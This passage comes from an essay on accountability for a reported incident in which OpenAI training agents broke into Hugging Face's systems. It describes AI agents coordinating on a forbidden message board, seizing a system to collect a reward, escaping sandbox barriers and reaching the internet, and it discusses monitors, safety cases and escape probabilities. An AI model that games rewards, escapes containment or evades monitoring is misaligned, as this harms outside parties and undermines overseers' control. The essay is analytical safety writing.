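OpenAI did find causes that people can understand without tracing a model's computations. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

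Training seems to have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds and so makes it more likely to repeat what it did. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and got its reward. OpenAI searched the written reasoning from one of the main model's training runs and found that such behaviour became more common as training went on. Agents also began to share things they should not have.

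An owner can similarly explain why a dog begs at the table by recalling who fed it there, without knowing anything about neurons. The explanation is useful because it suggests a remedy, which is to stop rewarding the behaviour. However, OpenAI was investigating itself, and METR did not check these findings. The findings also explain why many agents were inclined to break rules better than what any particular agent did. At least one agent on the board called the attack malicious and decided to stay out, and nobody has explained why it refused when hundreds of others joined.

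### Who answered for the attack

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

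OpenAI did not argue that its agents were responsible for themselves, as Air Canada appeared to argue about its chatbot. On Kiener's strict view of answerability, OpenAI owed Hugging Face an answer even if it had taken every precaution. There was also evidence that it was at fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The clearest was the alert of 27 June, when staff found agents using a forbidden message board but let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the board's significance before the attack.

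The outside investigation provided weaker accountability than it appears to. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added, and OpenAI chose the dates to cover and could remove confidential material from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR could question OpenAI and publish a judgement, but it could not punish the company or make it compensate anyone.

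The agreement also excluded how OpenAI handled the incident and how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR had recently urged companies to investigate what "motives" lay behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them.

OpenAI nevertheless made large changes. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported. It tightened the isolation of its test systems and greatly expanded its use of software to monitor its agents' written reasoning. Staff are now supposed to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within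 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's published plan covers security, monitoring, training and its response to incidents, but not compensation for Hugging Face.

### Blame for the last attack and assurance about the next

A supporter of the non-necessity thesis can reasonably cite this case as support. People used records, messages and interviews to establish which company's agents had attacked, what those agents had done, which warnings the company had missed and what it had to repair. They did this without examining the models' inner workings.

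A supporter of the inspection thesis can reply that Hugging Face also needs to know whether the break-in will happen again. The uncertainty about motive matters much more for that question. OpenAI is equally responsible whether its agents wanted answers or information about the scorer, but the remedies differ. Hiding the answers better might stop agents that want answers. Agents worried about an imaginary check might stop if someone told them how the scorer worked or gave them a way to report that a task was impossible. If neither motive was the real cause, both remedies could fail.

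Later events support this reply. In September an agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and had acted without asking the user's permission. The September escape was far less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face, but it shows that new barriers and promises had not solved the problem.

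Still, a company can give some assurance without understanding a model's motives. A zoo can promise visitors that its tiger will not reach them, even though nobody can read the tiger's brain, because the keepers know how high tigers jump. Such a promise is harder for OpenAI to make because each new model may be able to do things the last one could not, and its agents in July found weaknesses that nobody had known about. OpenAI therefore has to support its promise with evidence about what the next model can do.

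### What a safety case would have to show

Other dangerous industries write this kind of promise down as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because the models' new and complex abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

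A safety case for a training run might claim that agents are unlikely to try to get out, that barriers will stop those that try, and that staff will catch any that get through. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the claims can support one another. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, one in 100 tries to get out, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and staff miss one escape in 20. If the agents act independently, each has a 1 in 200,000 chance of escaping unnoticed, so there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one does.

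The agents at OpenAI did not act independently. There is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 that try to escape finds a gap, and if they can share what they learn, the others can use it too. With so many escapes, the monitors would almost certainly notice something. Outsiders' safety would then depend on whether somebody stopped the run, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June. The safety case would therefore need evidence about the people on duty as well as the models.

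OpenAI has some evidence for each claim. In early experiments, when OpenAI gave models the instructions and software it uses in its products, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its former level. It also says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring evidence is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI already knew what to look for and the July agents had written their plans down plainly, which GPT-6 Astra is less likely to do.

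The evidence about barriers is mixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, says the company had its strongest models attack its new defences. Its findings include escapes from strengthened enclosures, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. It is better for the company to find these weaknesses itself, but others may remain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has now introduced safety cases. The company admits that it cannot yet fully rely on its models to behave well during training, so it depends heavily on barriers and keeps its most advanced training off the live internet.

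Inspection of the models' internal states has begun to play a part in prevention. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring includes programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. In November OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safeguards. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. Another, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

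1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not lead them to do so.
3. They have not tried to do so in use inside the company.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Apollo can investigate all four without a full account of how the models work. Investigating the first would address the question that METR had to leave out. Apollo's team of six will have four months, compared with METR's six days, and can say publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements do not provide it.

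The fourth claim may become the hardest to support. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, therefore proposed shared limits on AI capabilities. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. Altman and Brockman also argued that even a system with the right aims could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

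Their proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. For now, an internal group of OpenAI's safety leaders may review the company's decisions on whether a model is safe enough to move to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Hugging Face, which was harmed when the precautions failed in July, is not part of either group.
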